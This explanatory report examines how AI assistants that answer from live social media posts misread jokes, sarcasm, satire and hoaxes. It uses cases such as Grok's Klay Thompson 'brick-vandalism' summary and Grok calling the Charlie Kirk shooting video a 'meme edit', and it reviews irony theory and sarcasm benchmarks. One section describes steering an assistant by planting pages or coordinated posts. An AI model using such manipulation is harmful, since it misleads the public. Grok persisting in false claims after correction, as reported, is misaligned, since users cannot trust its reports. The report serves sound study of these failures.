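# AI assistants that answer from live social media: jokes, sarcasm and coordinated posts

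## How an assistant turns live posts into an answer

A *search-augmented assistant* is a language model that searches web pages or social media posts when someone asks it a question, and writes its answer from what it finds. A language model without search can draw only on its training text, which ends some time before anyone uses the model. Search lets it answer questions about more recent events, including those of the same morning. The usual method is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input alongside the question before the model starts to write. Google, which uses RAG in its search engine, also calls it grounding and says it improves the "quality, accuracy, and freshness" of answers.

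Some platforms show people trending summaries without being asked. A *trending summary* is a headline and short account that a model writes from posts on a subject that has suddenly become popular. The summaries most relevant to this report appeared on X, formerly Twitter, whose assistant Grok comes from Elon Musk's company xAI. The company renamed itself SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*), and in October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). Its developer tools still use the name xAI.

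Many people ask such assistants factual questions. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last seven days of August 2025. In their sample of 41,735 public exchanges from that autumn, 51% sought information and 21.7% asked Grok to check a fact. Another language model classified the exchanges, and its labels matched those of human coders well but not perfectly. Half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after two days, so a single wrong reply usually reaches few people, while a wrong trending summary appears on a page that many people open.

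### From a question or a burst of posts to publication

In an invented example, an account parodying a city's transport department posts a photograph of a bridge with a giant rubber duck on it and the words "Bridge closed until further notice". Hundreds of people share it, and most of the replies are jokes about the duck. Then someone who has to cross the bridge asks an assistant whether it is open.

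The process starts with that question or, for a trending summary, with a burst, which is a sudden rise in the number of posts about something. Posts about the bridge would rise in the same way whether people were reporting a real closure, joking about one or arguing about the joke, so even at this first step the count doesn't show why people are posting.

Next, software or the model itself turns the question into one or more search queries. A keyword search finds posts that contain the same words, and a semantic search finds posts with a similar meaning. The parody post matches the question better than almost anything from the real department, which has no reason to announce that a bridge is open. Search also tends to return single posts, so it may leave out the message a post answers and the replies in which people laugh at it.

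A search finds more posts than the model can use, so the system ranks them and passes only the top results to the model. Ranking by popularity favours a good joke over a dull correction. Ranking by recency favours posts so new that nobody has replied to them yet. Ranking by relevance alone can bring up posts about last year's road closure alongside posts about today's traffic.

The software then copies the chosen posts into the model's input, but it may leave out important context, such as the author's name, the account's parody label, the date, the picture or a warning the platform attached. The model has no access to anything the software omits. In the bridge case, it may receive only the words "Bridge closed until further notice". Even someone who understands humour well couldn't tell from those words alone that the post is a joke. Some errors that look like poor comprehension therefore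 happen because the software left out context the model needed.

When the model condenses posts into an answer, it can easily drop attribution, so that "An account posted that the bridge is closed" becomes "the bridge is closed". It can also omit disagreement among the posts. If it writes in the style of a news report, it may add sentences that news reports usually contain.

In the last step, the assistant publishes the answer as a reply, a box above search results or a headline in a ranked list, with or without links to the posts behind it. Without links, readers cannot recover what the earlier steps removed. When people post about the answer, the next search can find those posts too.

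### The Klay Thompson summary

X began testing trending summaries in early April 2024. According to Quartz, they replaced the trending section for paying users, and Grok wrote a headline and one paragraph for each from the latest posts. On its first day, X's updated Explore page promoted a false headline about an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv, as Nieman Lab noted. Within days, Grok had also presented jokes about a solar eclipse as news.

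On 16 April the Golden State Warriors, a basketball team, lost 118–94 to the Sacramento Kings (Italiano, *Twitter’s Latest Broken Feature, An AI-Powered Trending Tab, Accuses Klay Thompson*), ending their season. Warriors guard Klay Thompson missed all ten of his shots in 32 minutes and did not score, according to Sports Illustrated's *Klay Thompson Opens Up About Somber Walk Off the Court* (2024). In basketball slang a "brick" is a shot that hits the rim and does not go in, so users joked that Thompson had been throwing bricks.

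They also shared a *copypasta*, a block of text that people copy and repost word for word. Know Your Meme's *Twitter's AI-powered 'Trending' Tab Thinks Warriors Player Klay Thompson Went On Literal* (2024) preserves it. The speaker, a frightened homeowner, finds the house vandalised with bricks, calls the sheriff and, when asked who did it, names Klay Thompson. Several basketball satire accounts also posted mock reports, according to Sportskeeda (2024).

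Grok's headline, which Gizmodo quotes, was "Klay Thompson Accused in Bizarre Brick-Vandalism Spree". Engadget's *X’s AI bot is so dumb it can’t tell the difference* reproduces the paragraph under the headline, and Italiano's article repeats it almost word for word. The story was fifth on the trending list when Engadget wrote about it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (2024) says the chatbot made up details including the broken windows, the investigation, the shocked community and the absence of injuries, but a comparison with the copypasta suggests that it did not make these up.

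| Grok's summary | The copied joke |
|---|---|
| Thompson stands accused | The homeowner names him to the police |
| Bricks damaged "multiple houses" | Bricks damaged "my house" |
| "Several individuals" reported damage | One first-person text, which many accounts posted |
| Bricks shattered windows | The homeowner's window is gone |
| Authorities are investigating | The sheriff responds and police ask who did it |
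| The community is "shaken" | The homeowner's hands were shaking |
| No injuries | The homeowner is "ok" |
| The houses are in Sacramento | No counterpart, but the game took place there |
| Thompson has made no statement, and the motive is unclear | No counterpart |

This match is an inference from two texts, since X never released the posts Grok was given. But so many correspondences in such a short joke are unlikely to be chance. If the match is right, Grok invented little. It summarised the joke fairly closely but took it literally, and the lines without a counterpart are stock phrases from crime reporting. More speculatively, Grok may have written "houses" and "several individuals" because it counted many copies of one post as many victims.

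Unfamiliar slang surely played a part in Grok's mistake, and it is the usual explanation. *Incident 1183* (2025), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, gives that explanation and relies only on Engadget's report. But the copypasta contains no slang phrase to decode; it describes bricks and a broken window. To see the joke, a model had to connect a burglary-style story with a basketball game, or notice that hundreds of strangers were telling it in identical words. An automatic check that compared the summary with the posts behind it, sentence by sentence, would probably have passed most of the summary.

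The public record only partly explains how posts reached Grok, and the best evidence is about the kind of material it used. Musk told the newsletter Big Technology, in *Elon Musk’s Plan For AI News*, that Grok would not look at the text of articles and would rely on social posts, "sometimes tens of thousands" of them for one summary. Igor Babuschkin of xAI described the aim as "making Grok understand the news purely from what is posted on X". Both spoke a few weeks after the Thompson story and were partly describing plans, so their statements are good but imperfect evidence of how Grok worked on 16 April. If the same design was already in place, a match report could have reached the model only through users who posted about it.

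The remaining steps up to publication are inferred. Know Your Meme supposed that the large number of copies triggered the summary, which is plausible, but X did not publish the trigger, the search or the ranking. It also did not disclose whether the model received account names, satire labels, images or replies with the posts, or whether a person checked the summary before it was published.

The story ran above a fine-print warning that Grok "can make mistakes" and a request to verify its outputs. According to Engadget, basketball fans responded with posts that sarcastically verified the story. Know Your Meme reported that the summary stayed up even though numerous posts on the same platform as the joke, some of them viral, had pointed out the error. Outsiders cannot tell whether those posts never reached the model or reached it and made no difference.

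X kept the product, and on 3 May 2024 its engineering account announced the summaries to Premium subscribers under the name Stories (*Grok AI Starts Summarizing News for X Stories Feature*, 2024). The Decoder's *X's latest AI news is both ambitious and a recipe for chaos* identified a weakness in using only what users write, since commenters can misrepresent the news and someone can deliberately manipulate them.

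### How the main products read social media in late 2026

Grok now has more ways to look at a post in context. xAI's *X Search*, a developer page last updated on 10 October 2026, lists four functions: a keyword search that sorts posts by "Top" or "Latest", a semantic search, a search for users, and a thread fetch that returns a post with its parent posts and replies. The model chooses which to call and how often, so it sees the replies that expose a joke only if it makes a separate request for them. It can't see pictures or videos unless the developer switches them on, so by default it would miss a joke that depends on one. Developers can also restrict the search to up to 20 named accounts, or exclude up to 20.

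Those rules apply to outside developers, and Grok inside X may run on different settings. X says on a help page that Grok decides whether to search public posts and the wider web, so an answer no longer has to rely on posts alone. X also warns there that Grok may "missummarize, or miss some context".

Trending summaries, by contrast, are still summaries of posts. X offers them to developers as a data feed in which each story has a headline, a paragraph, a disclaimer and the ID numbers of a cluster of posts. The sample in the documentation, from November 2025, is about a fall in the share price of the company Nebius. Its paragraph gives quarterly revenue and the share price, and follows these figures directly with X users' opinion that the dip is a chance to buy. The sample lists ten post IDs but doesn't link any particular sentence to a particular post. The list is still an improvement on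 2024, when Musk conceded that Grok needed to do better at displaying the relevant posts.

Google has two kinds of AI answer: AI Overviews, which appear among ordinary search results, and AI Mode, which works as a conversation. Both use RAG on top of Google's normal index and ranking. They also use what Google calls query fan-out, in which the model writes several related queries and runs them at the same time. A question about weeds in a lawn might produce separate searches for herbicides, removal without chemicals, and prevention. Social media posts are one kind of page among many in this system, and Google relies on its ranking and spam filters to keep bad ones out. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* described the Overviews as built to present information that top web results back up.

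Google has displayed posts more prominently since May 2026. Budaraju (2026), in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, announced that AI answers would preview perspectives from public discussions and social media, with the creator's name, handle or community beside the link. These labels keep some of the information about authors that a summary usually loses. MacRumors' *Google Search AI Mode Gets 'Expert Advice' From Reddit and Social Media* (2026) reported that Google's own screenshots sometimes show such posts under the heading "Expert Advice", while other answers may use "Community Perspectives". A person posting in a photography forum may be an expert, but the "Expert Advice" heading does not depend on anyone having checked. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* states that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and that users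 cannot turn them off, though they can choose a filter that shows only web links.

For ChatGPT, the nearest public description is *Web search*, OpenAI's guide for developers who build on its models. The model decides whether to search. It can then run a query, open a page and look for something within it, and the stronger models refine their searches as they read. The guide mentions special live feeds for sports, weather and finance but none for a social network, so posts arrive as web pages. One setting controls how much of the retrieved text the model receives. Another lets developers allow or block up to 100 websites, and OpenAI's sample query about a diabetes drug blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. The guide says the model often consults more sources than it cites, so a forum post can affect an answer without appearing among its links.

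ChatGPT's reliance on forums varies. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) reported that ChatGPT's citation rate for Reddit fell from 1.8% in June 2025 to 1.2% in October, according to the analytics firm Profound. That is a drop of a third in four months, though Axios called it slight.

At the other extreme, Reddit's own tool, Reddit Answers, runs on Google's Gemini model and uses only Reddit posts and comments, according to Make Tech Easier's *Reddit Just Got Smarter*. Readers who want the arguments and jokes behind a summary can open the original thread, as TechRadar's *Reddit to add new AI tool to get you the information* explained when the tool was in testing. Like X's trending summaries, Reddit Answers has no outside article to check a false post against, whereas Google and ChatGPT can find one if someone has already written it.

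### Misread intent and steered evidence

An assistant that reads live posts can go wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. One is *misread intent*, in which the model misunderstands what people mean in ordinary conversation. It happens with a *non-literal post*, whose author does not mean what the words literally say. Misread intent can lead to a *misreport*, an answer that states the content of a joke as fact, as with Thompson, or to a *false dismissal*, in which the assistant treats a true report as a joke or a fake. Making a model more likely to reject odd stories reduces misreports but risks more false dismissals, because some odd stories are true.

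The other is *steered evidence*, where someone arranges what the model will find by planting a false page or having many accounts post to a common plan. The model may then understand every post correctly and still give a wrong answer. Detecting irony doesn't help with a lie written to sound sincere, but it does help to know who wrote the posts and whether they got the claim from one another. That knowledge would have done little about the fans' posts behind the Thompson story, since nothing suggests that the fans were fake accounts or planned to deceive anyone.

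The problems can overlap in a single case. People copied the homeowner's story for fun, but the software may have treated the copies as separate witness accounts, which is also what an organised campaign tries to achieve. Fans later posted mock confirmations, also as a joke, and each one gave Grok another post to summarise.

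## Idiom, sarcasm, satire, hoaxes and memes

People write things they do not mean literally in several ways, and an assistant can misread each for a different reason. These ways differ in whether the author believes the literal words, whether an author who doesn't believe them wants readers to notice, and what readers must know to notice.

| Kind of post | Does the author believe the literal words? | Does the author want readers to notice? | What a reader must know |
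|---|---|---|---|
| *Idiom*: a fixed phrase whose meaning does not follow from its words | Usually not, but few authors think about it | Readers who know the phrase understand it without noticing anything | The phrase |
| *Sarcasm*: a remark that mocks someone or something, often by seeming to praise it | Usually not | Yes | The situation, and the opinion or hope that the remark mocks |
| *Satire*: an invented account, often in the form of news, that ridicules its subject | No | Yes | The subject, and often who published it |
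| *Hoax*: a false statement that its author wants people to believe, at least for a while | No | No, or not yet | Something from outside the post |
| *Meme*: a phrase, picture or clip that people copy and adapt, expecting others to recognise it | It varies from one poster to the next | They want readers to recognise the pattern | Earlier versions |

Something is a meme because of how it spreads, whatever the people spreading it intend, so a meme can also be satire or a hoax. The story about Klay Thompson's bricks was both satire and a meme.

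Philosophers and linguists have mostly written about *irony*, which includes sarcasm as its mocking kind. They disagree about what an ironic speaker is doing, but under each of their theories, a reader needs something that a search may not supply.

### How a hearer gets from words to meaning

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained how people convey something different from what their words say. He assumed that people in a conversation expect one another to cooperate by saying only what they believe and have evidence for, giving as much information as the other person needs, staying relevant and being clear. He called these rules maxims. A speaker *flouts* a maxim by breaking it so blatantly that nobody could suspect an attempt to mislead. The hearer then looks for an implied meaning, which Grice called an *implicature*, that would make the remark cooperative.

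In Grice's example of irony, X has betrayed a secret of A's to a business rival, and A tells people who know about it, "X is a fine friend". They can see that A does not believe this, and A knows they can. Unless the remark is pointless, A must be trying to tell them something else, most obviously that X is not a fine friend.

Grice listed what a hearer uses to work out what a speaker implies: the conventional meaning of the words, the maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that both people have all of this and know that they do. A language model has the first two and a great deal of background knowledge from its training text. It lacks the context when the software copies a post without its thread. Better software could restore the thread but not the shared knowledge, because the author was writing for followers and didn't consider what an assistant would know. Grice also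 described two people who speak obscurely in front of a child so that only they will understand. An assistant reading other people's posts is often in the child's position, although nobody meant to exclude it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a remark that could easily turn up in a live search. A dispatcher in sunny Denver asks a truck driver about his weather. The driver, who is trying to cross the mountains in a blizzard, answers, "The weather's lovely." An assistant looking for conditions on that road might retrieve his answer and nothing about the snow.

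### Echo and pretence

On Grice's account, the friends understand A by reversing the words. Sperber and Wilson (1998) argued in *Irony and relevance* that reversal cannot explain irony. In one of their examples, a mother looks at her child's filthy room and says, "I love children who keep their rooms clean." She is clearly being ironic, but she believes what she says and does not mean the opposite.

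They propose instead that an ironic speaker *echoes* a thought and shows distance from it. The thought may be something another person has just said, an expectation, or a general standard of how things should go. The mother echoes the idea that her remark would suit the moment, as it would if the room were clean.

The echoic account also explains why people use praise to criticise far more often than they use criticism to praise. Speakers can always echo the common wish that things go well, but they can echo a negative expectation only if someone held it. If John reaches the semi-final of a tennis tournament, Mary can joke that he "was certainly knocked out early" only if someone had expected or hoped that he would be. An assistant that saw Mary's remark without the earlier prediction would have a false result and no sign that she was joking. The evidence it needs is often in the post she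 was answering.

Clark and Gerrig proposed a rival account in *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984), in which the speaker pretends to be someone with poor judgment addressing an uninitiated audience, and expects the real audience to recognize the pretense. This account fits satire particularly well. The Onion, a satirical American newspaper, reports absurdities as if it were an earnest newsroom whose readers would believe them. An assistant that repeats an Onion story as fact is treating the story as those imaginary readers would.

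The echo and pretence accounts of irony overlap so much that some theorists have thought them indistinguishable, according to Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*. Others, such as Popa-Wyatt (2014), have combined them. On the echo account, an assistant should look for the earlier remark that a post echoes, and there seems to be no reason not to also check who is posting and whose voice they have adopted, as the pretence account suggests.

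Some posts can't be definitely classed as sarcastic or sincere, even with plenty of evidence. Sperber and Wilson read Alice's remark to Humpty Dumpty that he seems "very clever at explaining words" as a mixture of awe, bafflement and a touch of irony. A system that labels every post either sarcastic or sincere has to choose one label for such a remark, even though neither fully describes it.

Other ironic phrases have become idioms. Few people hear "fat chance" as irony any more, and Sperber and Wilson suggest that hearers now interpret it automatically. A model can learn such a phrase from its training text, where it occurs many times, but that text won't include a joke that people started making this morning.

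### Poe's law, and why a hoax may give no sign

In 2005, during an argument about creationism on a Christian web forum, Nathan Poe wrote that "without a winking smiley or other blatant display of humor", any parody of a creationist would fool somebody. *Poe's Law*, in the Skeptic's Dictionary, quotes the remark. People have since extended the idea to parodies of any extreme view.

Poe's law is the claim that at least one reader will mistake a parody for the real thing. People sometimes cite it as if it meant that nobody can tell the two apart. Poe's weaker claim is harder to dispute, because one deceived reader in a hundred thousand is enough to confirm it. An AI assistant may be that reader, and it passes its mistake on to everyone who asks about the topic.

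The Skeptic's Dictionary describes how its own author, who writes about deceptions, mistook a parody for a real report. His editor sent him a link to a report on a "Creation Science Fair", with a note saying that he liked the part about how women are different from men. The website was a parody, but the editor gave no sign that it was a joke, so for the author it worked as a hoax. The words of a post therefore do not always settle whether it is satire or a hoax, because someone who passes satire on as if it were serious can turn it into a hoax without changing the text.

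A hoaxer also has a reason to remove the cues that a satirist needs readers to notice, because a hoax fails if readers notice one. In Grice's terms, the satirist flouts the maxim of truthfulness, breaking it openly, while the hoaxer misleads people by violating it "quietly and unostentatiously". A competent hoax therefore reads like a sincere report, so any evidence against it has to come from outside the post.

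Some hoaxes were about an AI assistant. After Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, people shared screenshots of its strange answers, along with many fakes. Google wrote in *AI Overviews* that the supposed answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression "never appeared", and advised anyone who saw such a screenshot to run the search themselves. But Google was also removing real answers, so failing to reproduce an answer did not prove that a screenshot was fake. Google's records could show which screenshots were real, but Google had an interest in the result.

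Trolls sometimes write for two audiences at once. In 2008, some posed as an organised group of child abusers on the message board of Oprah Winfrey's television show and worked internet memes into their threat. Other trolls could recognise the memes, while everyone else saw what looked like a confession. The trolls wanted some readers to notice the pretence and others to miss it, so there is no single answer to whether they meant it to be noticed.

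### Glue, rocks and an earthquake

When a user asked Google how to stop cheese sliding off a pizza, the AI Overview suggested adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to the sauce. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the idea to an 11-year-old comment by a Reddit user of that name. Google attributed such answers to "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums", which doesn't settle whether Fucksmith meant readers to recognise the joke or be fooled by it. The comment carried no satire label, so readers had to rely on knowing that glue is not food. It also answered the question directly, since glue does make things stick, and this may have made the search system more likely to rate it as relevant.

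When asked how many rocks a person should eat each day, Google's AI Overview replied that geologists recommend "at least one small rock a day". Almost the same words appear in a 2021 Onion headline, according to The A.V. Club's *Google's AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion*. Google explained that a geology software company had republished the piece on its website, and the AI Overview linked to that site. The republication matters more than the headline because advice about rocks looks more credible on a geology company's website than on The Onion's, where readers can recognise satire from the publisher's name.

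Google said that practically nobody had asked the question before the screenshots spread, and that hardly any website had seriously considered it. It called this a data void, a common term for a subject with little good material. Serious writers rarely explain that people should not eat rocks, so a joke can easily be the best match for a question like this.

Another query, about the colour of the CIA's highlighters, returned "black", which came from a 2005 Onion joke. Readers get the joke only if they know that the agency blacks out its documents.

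In early April 2024, after an earthquake in New York, X users joked that the mayor, Eric Adams, was filling the subway with thousands of officers who would gun the earthquake down if it tried to come back. Grok turned these live posts into a news item, as The Decoder reported, and OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation by Mistaking Jokes for Real News* (2024) lists it as an incident. The joke fits the pretence account because it has the form of an official announcement, with users speaking as a city hall that treats every problem as a matter for the police. The earthquake and the mayor were real, but Grok also reported the invented police deployment as fact.

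Lost context is only a partial excuse for these three misreports. A reader could have rejected each one from the words alone, because people do not eat glue or rocks and nobody can shoot an earthquake. Catching a plausible joke, such as the invented parody post about a closed bridge, requires knowing who wrote it, since bridges do close.

### Drug advice that was probably sincere

In October 2025 a moderator found that Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search tool, had presented heroin as a treatment for pain. Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* doubted that the tool could handle the "snark, sarcasm, or potential bad advice" of Reddit's users. The answer may seem like another case of software taking a joke literally.

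The Reddit comment about heroin appears to be sincere, though the full thread might show otherwise. Futurism's *Reddit's AI Suggests That People Suffering Chronic Pain Try Opioids* reproduces the tool's answer, which said that one user credited heroin with saving their life but also said it had led to addiction. The answer then quoted the user: "Heroin, ironically, has saved my life in those instances." "Ironically" here marks a paradox, that a dangerous drug helped. Sperber and Wilson distinguish this irony of situation from verbal irony, in which a speaker mocks the thought behind the words. Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) quotes the health worker who tested the tool. The worker also described the post as a personal claim that heroin controlled the writer's chronic pain, and said it urged people to give up prescribed medicines for heroin.

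If the comment was sincere, Reddit Answers read it correctly and even attributed it to "one Redditor". The harm came from offering one person's testimony in reply to a question about medical uses. Just before, the tool had made a similar choice under a thread in a forum for family doctors, where it suggested an answer about managing pain without opioids that recommended kratom, a plant extract. The US Food and Drug Administration warns that kratom can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction, as 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* noted. Perfect detection of sarcasm would not have stopped either answer, because a sincere author can still be wrong.

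### A real shooting taken for a joke

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the right-wing activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah, and videos of the shooting spread on X. The news agency AFP, in a report carried by Gulfshore Business, quoted Grok telling users that the video was "a meme edit", meaning a clip altered as a joke, and that Kirk was fine. Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-founded a company that detects fakes, told AFP that his team had analysed several of the videos and found no sign of tampering.

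Grok made this mistake repeatedly. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* reports that when a user asked whether Kirk could have survived, Grok answered that he "takes the roast in stride with a laugh". Grok kept to this story after another user objected that the bullet had hit Kirk in the neck. CBS News found a dozen replies from the day after the killing in which Grok said Kirk was alive. Perplexity's account on X made a similar mistake, calling the shooting a "hypothetical scenario" in a post it later deleted.

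These replies are false dismissals, and nobody outside the companies can say exactly what produced them. S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State University suggested to CBS News that such systems rely on how likely an event is, and may also pick up posts that question it. That explanation is plausible because joke edits are common on X and footage of a real assassination is extremely rare. A system that relied on frequency alone would label apparent assassination footage an edit and usually be right, but it would be wrong about real assassinations, the kind of event that leads people to ask an assistant for news.

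The earthquake story seems to call for more suspicion and the Kirk replies for less, so a single level of suspicion would not suit both. Police cannot shoot an earthquake, whereas a gunman can shoot a speaker, though this seldom happens. An event's impossibility is good evidence that a post about it is a joke, but its rarity is not. The two errors also cause different harms. Reporting a joke as fact may defame someone or recommend something harmful, while dismissing a real event as false can lead people to believe they are safe when they are not. The Utah gunman was still at large when AFP published its report.

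### One sentence from three accounts

Suppose three accounts each post "Dana Cole set the arena on fire last night" on the same morning. Cole is an invented singer who gave a concert there. One account belongs to a fan, one publishes satire, and one belongs to the city's police department.

The fan is using an idiom and means that the concert was thrilling. The satirist has written a mock crime report, perhaps because Cole is famous for dull concerts. The police are reporting arson. An assistant that receives only the text sees three identical strings and, as with the bridge post, has no way to tell which is which. It might also count them as three reports of a fire.

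The account names make the most likely readings obvious, but not certain. The fan may have been in the building when the curtains caught fire. Police departments sometimes joke online, and someone may have taken over the account. A disappointed fan could even post the sentence sarcastically, and readers would then have to interpret it in two steps, first from a fire to a thrilling concert, then to a dreary one. Grice described the same two steps in "You are the cream in my coffee", said to someone the speaker can't stand.

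Other details would help more than the name alone. If the police post includes an appeal for witnesses and the fan's post includes a clip of the encore, the assistant can be much more confident in each reading. The order in which it reads the posts could also matter. An assistant that has correctly learned the joke from fifty fans' posts may mistake the police report for another copy of it and dismiss the only account of a real fire.

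### Why a joke can be true

Once a system has recognised a joke, it is tempting to let it conclude that the content is false. Written out, the argument runs:

1. The author of this post is joking.
2. People who are joking do not believe their literal words.
3. If the author does not believe the words, they are false.
4. So the content of the post is false.

Premise 1 is a judgement about intent, and Alice's remark shows that it is sometimes only partly true. A joke may also cover only part of a post. Someone who writes "Great, the bridge is closed again, I love this city" is being sarcastic about the city but does mean that the bridge is closed.

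Premise 2 fails for the mother and the untidy room because she believes what she says. It also fails for published writing such as Gizmodo's article on the earthquake story, which was headlined "Eric Adams Did Not Send Cops to the Earth's Core". The headline is a joke, since nobody had mentioned the Earth's core, but it is also true. An assistant that took it to mean the opposite, or discarded it as humour, would miss a correction.

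Premise 3 assumes that the author is well informed. A person who writes "Oh sure, the mayor has resigned" does not believe it, but may not have seen the news yet. On the echoic account, sarcastic people will regularly be wrong in this way, because they often echo claims that others make seriously, and some of those claims are right.

What does follow from premise 1 is more modest: the author is not vouching for whatever part of the post is a joke. That takes away one reason to believe the words without supplying a reason to disbelieve them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a joke should count. For a claim *C*,

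odds of *C* after seeing the post = odds of *C* before × (probability of the post if *C* is true ÷ probability of the post if *C* is false).

If the bridge closes on one morning in twenty, the odds of a closure before anyone posts are 1 to 19, or 5%. The parody account is equally likely to post its picture of the giant duck whether or not the bridge is open, so the post leaves the probability at 5%. But if a sarcastic complaint about a closed bridge is ten times as likely on mornings when it is closed, such a complaint raises the odds to 10 to 19, or about 34%. A system that equated sarcasm with falsehood would move the estimate towards zero instead. Similarly, the jokes about New York's police were good evidence that there had been an earthquake, though they were no evidence of a deployment.

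Grok's reply wrongly claimed that the video was a joke and concluded from this that Kirk was unharmed. Even if the video had been a joke, that conclusion would not have followed, because people also make fake clips of real events. Farid told AFP that he had seen some AI-generated videos alongside the authentic ones. If Grok had found only a clip that it took for an edit, the accurate reply would have been that it did not know whether Kirk had been shot.

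## How well language models detect sarcasm and read sarcastic sources

An assistant that reads live posts has to *label* posts as sarcastic or not, and to *answer* correctly when its evidence is sarcastic. A model can do one without the other. Given a sarcastic complaint about a closed bridge, one model might miss the sarcasm but still report the closure, while another might recognise the sarcasm but wrongly conclude that the bridge is open.

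### Where the correct labels come from

To score a model on labelling sarcasm, researchers need to know which posts are sarcastic. *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm* (Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli, 2017) uses labels that Reddit users gave their own comments. Users often end a sarcastic comment with "/s", and the paper's collection, SARC, treats comments with that mark as sarcastic. SARC holds 533 million comments from 2009 to 2017, about 1.3 million of them marked. The researchers kept only comments by people who had already used "/s", since others might not know about it. They also left out replies to sarcastic comments, because people often answer sarcasm with more sarcasm and don't mark it.

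In a check of 500 Reddit comments without the sarcasm mark "/s", about 2% were clearly sarcastic, while only 0.25% of the whole collection had the mark. If that small sample is typical, users left about eight sarcastic comments unmarked for each one they marked. People may add "/s" mainly when they expect to be misread, so the marked comments may not be typical sarcasm.

*iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) is a dataset of tweets whose writers labelled them as sarcastic or not. Each Twitter user linked to one sarcastic tweet and three others, explained why the first was sarcastic, and rewrote it to say the same thing plainly. After quality checks, 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets remained. None contained a hashtag such as #sarcasm, which earlier researchers had used to find sarcastic tweets.

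Three other people then labelled each tweet reserved for testing. Oprea and Magdy used Cohen's kappa to measure how much these people agreed with each other. Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Each pair scored between 0.36 and 0.39, which is weak. The majority label missed 26 (30%) of the 87 tweets that their writers meant sarcastically. Of the 111 tweets that the majority labelled sarcastic, 50 (45%) were not meant that way.

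Readers did better on SARC. Khodak and colleagues showed five people a full thread with two replies and asked which reply was sarcastic. Individuals were correct 81.6% of the time on average, and the majority's answer was correct 92% of the time. This task is easier because guessing gives the right answer half the time, but seeing the thread may also have helped.

An older set of tweets shows how much readers depend on an explicit mark of sarcasm, like the "winking smiley" in Poe's law. Researchers collected tweets with sarcasm hashtags, deleted the hashtags and asked people to label the remaining text. Oprea and Magdy retrieved the tweets that were still online and found that those readers had labelled 58% of the originally tagged tweets as non-sarcastic.

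Readers' backgrounds also affect how they label sarcasm. When Indian linguists relabelled the same set, which Americans had labelled first, they disagreed with the Americans more than the Americans disagreed among themselves. Models seem to have a similar problem. On BESSTIE, a benchmark of sentiment and sarcasm in Australian, Indian and other varieties of English, models do worse on varieties such as Indian English, especially at detecting sarcasm. An assistant may therefore be more likely to misreport a joke in Indian English than the same kind of joke in American English.

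Some researchers have moved away from yes-or-no labels. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024) had both the people who wrote conversational replies and outside readers rate how sarcastic the replies were on a six-point scale, which suits remarks that are only partly sarcastic. *Nek Minit* (2025) adds written explanations to 300 sarcastic texts from BESSTIE and lets a model answer that it needs more context, which is often the right answer for a post without its thread. But every text in that test was sarcastic, so the results don't measure how often a model would mistake a sincere post for sarcasm.

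### What models have scored

Before large language models, programs were bad at detecting sarcasm that wasn't marked with a hashtag. Oprea and Magdy tested them using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged posts that are sarcastic with the share of sarcastic posts found. The best program scored 0.874 on tweets that researchers had collected by hashtag but only 0.364 on tweets labelled by the people who wrote them. Human readers scored 0.616.

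*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) built a harder sarcasm test from SARC. Each of the test's 200 questions contains three Reddit posts with replies, and a model gets credit only if it labels all three replies correctly, so guessing would score 12.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with 38.5%, which means it labelled about 73% of single replies correctly if its errors on the three were independent. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, was far better than GPT-4o at arithmetic and logic puzzles but scored only 24% on sarcasm, or about 62% for single replies under the same assumption.

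Step-by-step reasoning has had mixed results elsewhere. *RAM-SD* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on four older collections of forum posts, television dialogue and tweets. The model's average F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 67.8 when it answered directly and 55.7 when it reasoned step by step. It reached 77.7 as part of a system that showed it six similar posts with their labels. The system also divided the analysis among several specialised prompts, including one for finding clashes between a remark and what people would normally expect.

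*Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models could identify which of seven kinds of sarcasm, if any, a line of television dialogue contained. Step-by-step reasoning improved the accuracy of all five, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 57%. But this figure depends heavily on the lines that weren't sarcastic, 91% of which Claude classified correctly. In each sarcastic category, it classified between 6% and 33% of the lines correctly.

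Gao and colleagues also had models compare the emotion of a remark with that of the situation. With this step, Claude did better in six of the seven sarcastic categories and no worse in the seventh, but its accuracy on lines without sarcasm fell from 91% to 66%. A similar change to a live assistant would make it catch more jokes but also dismiss more true reports.

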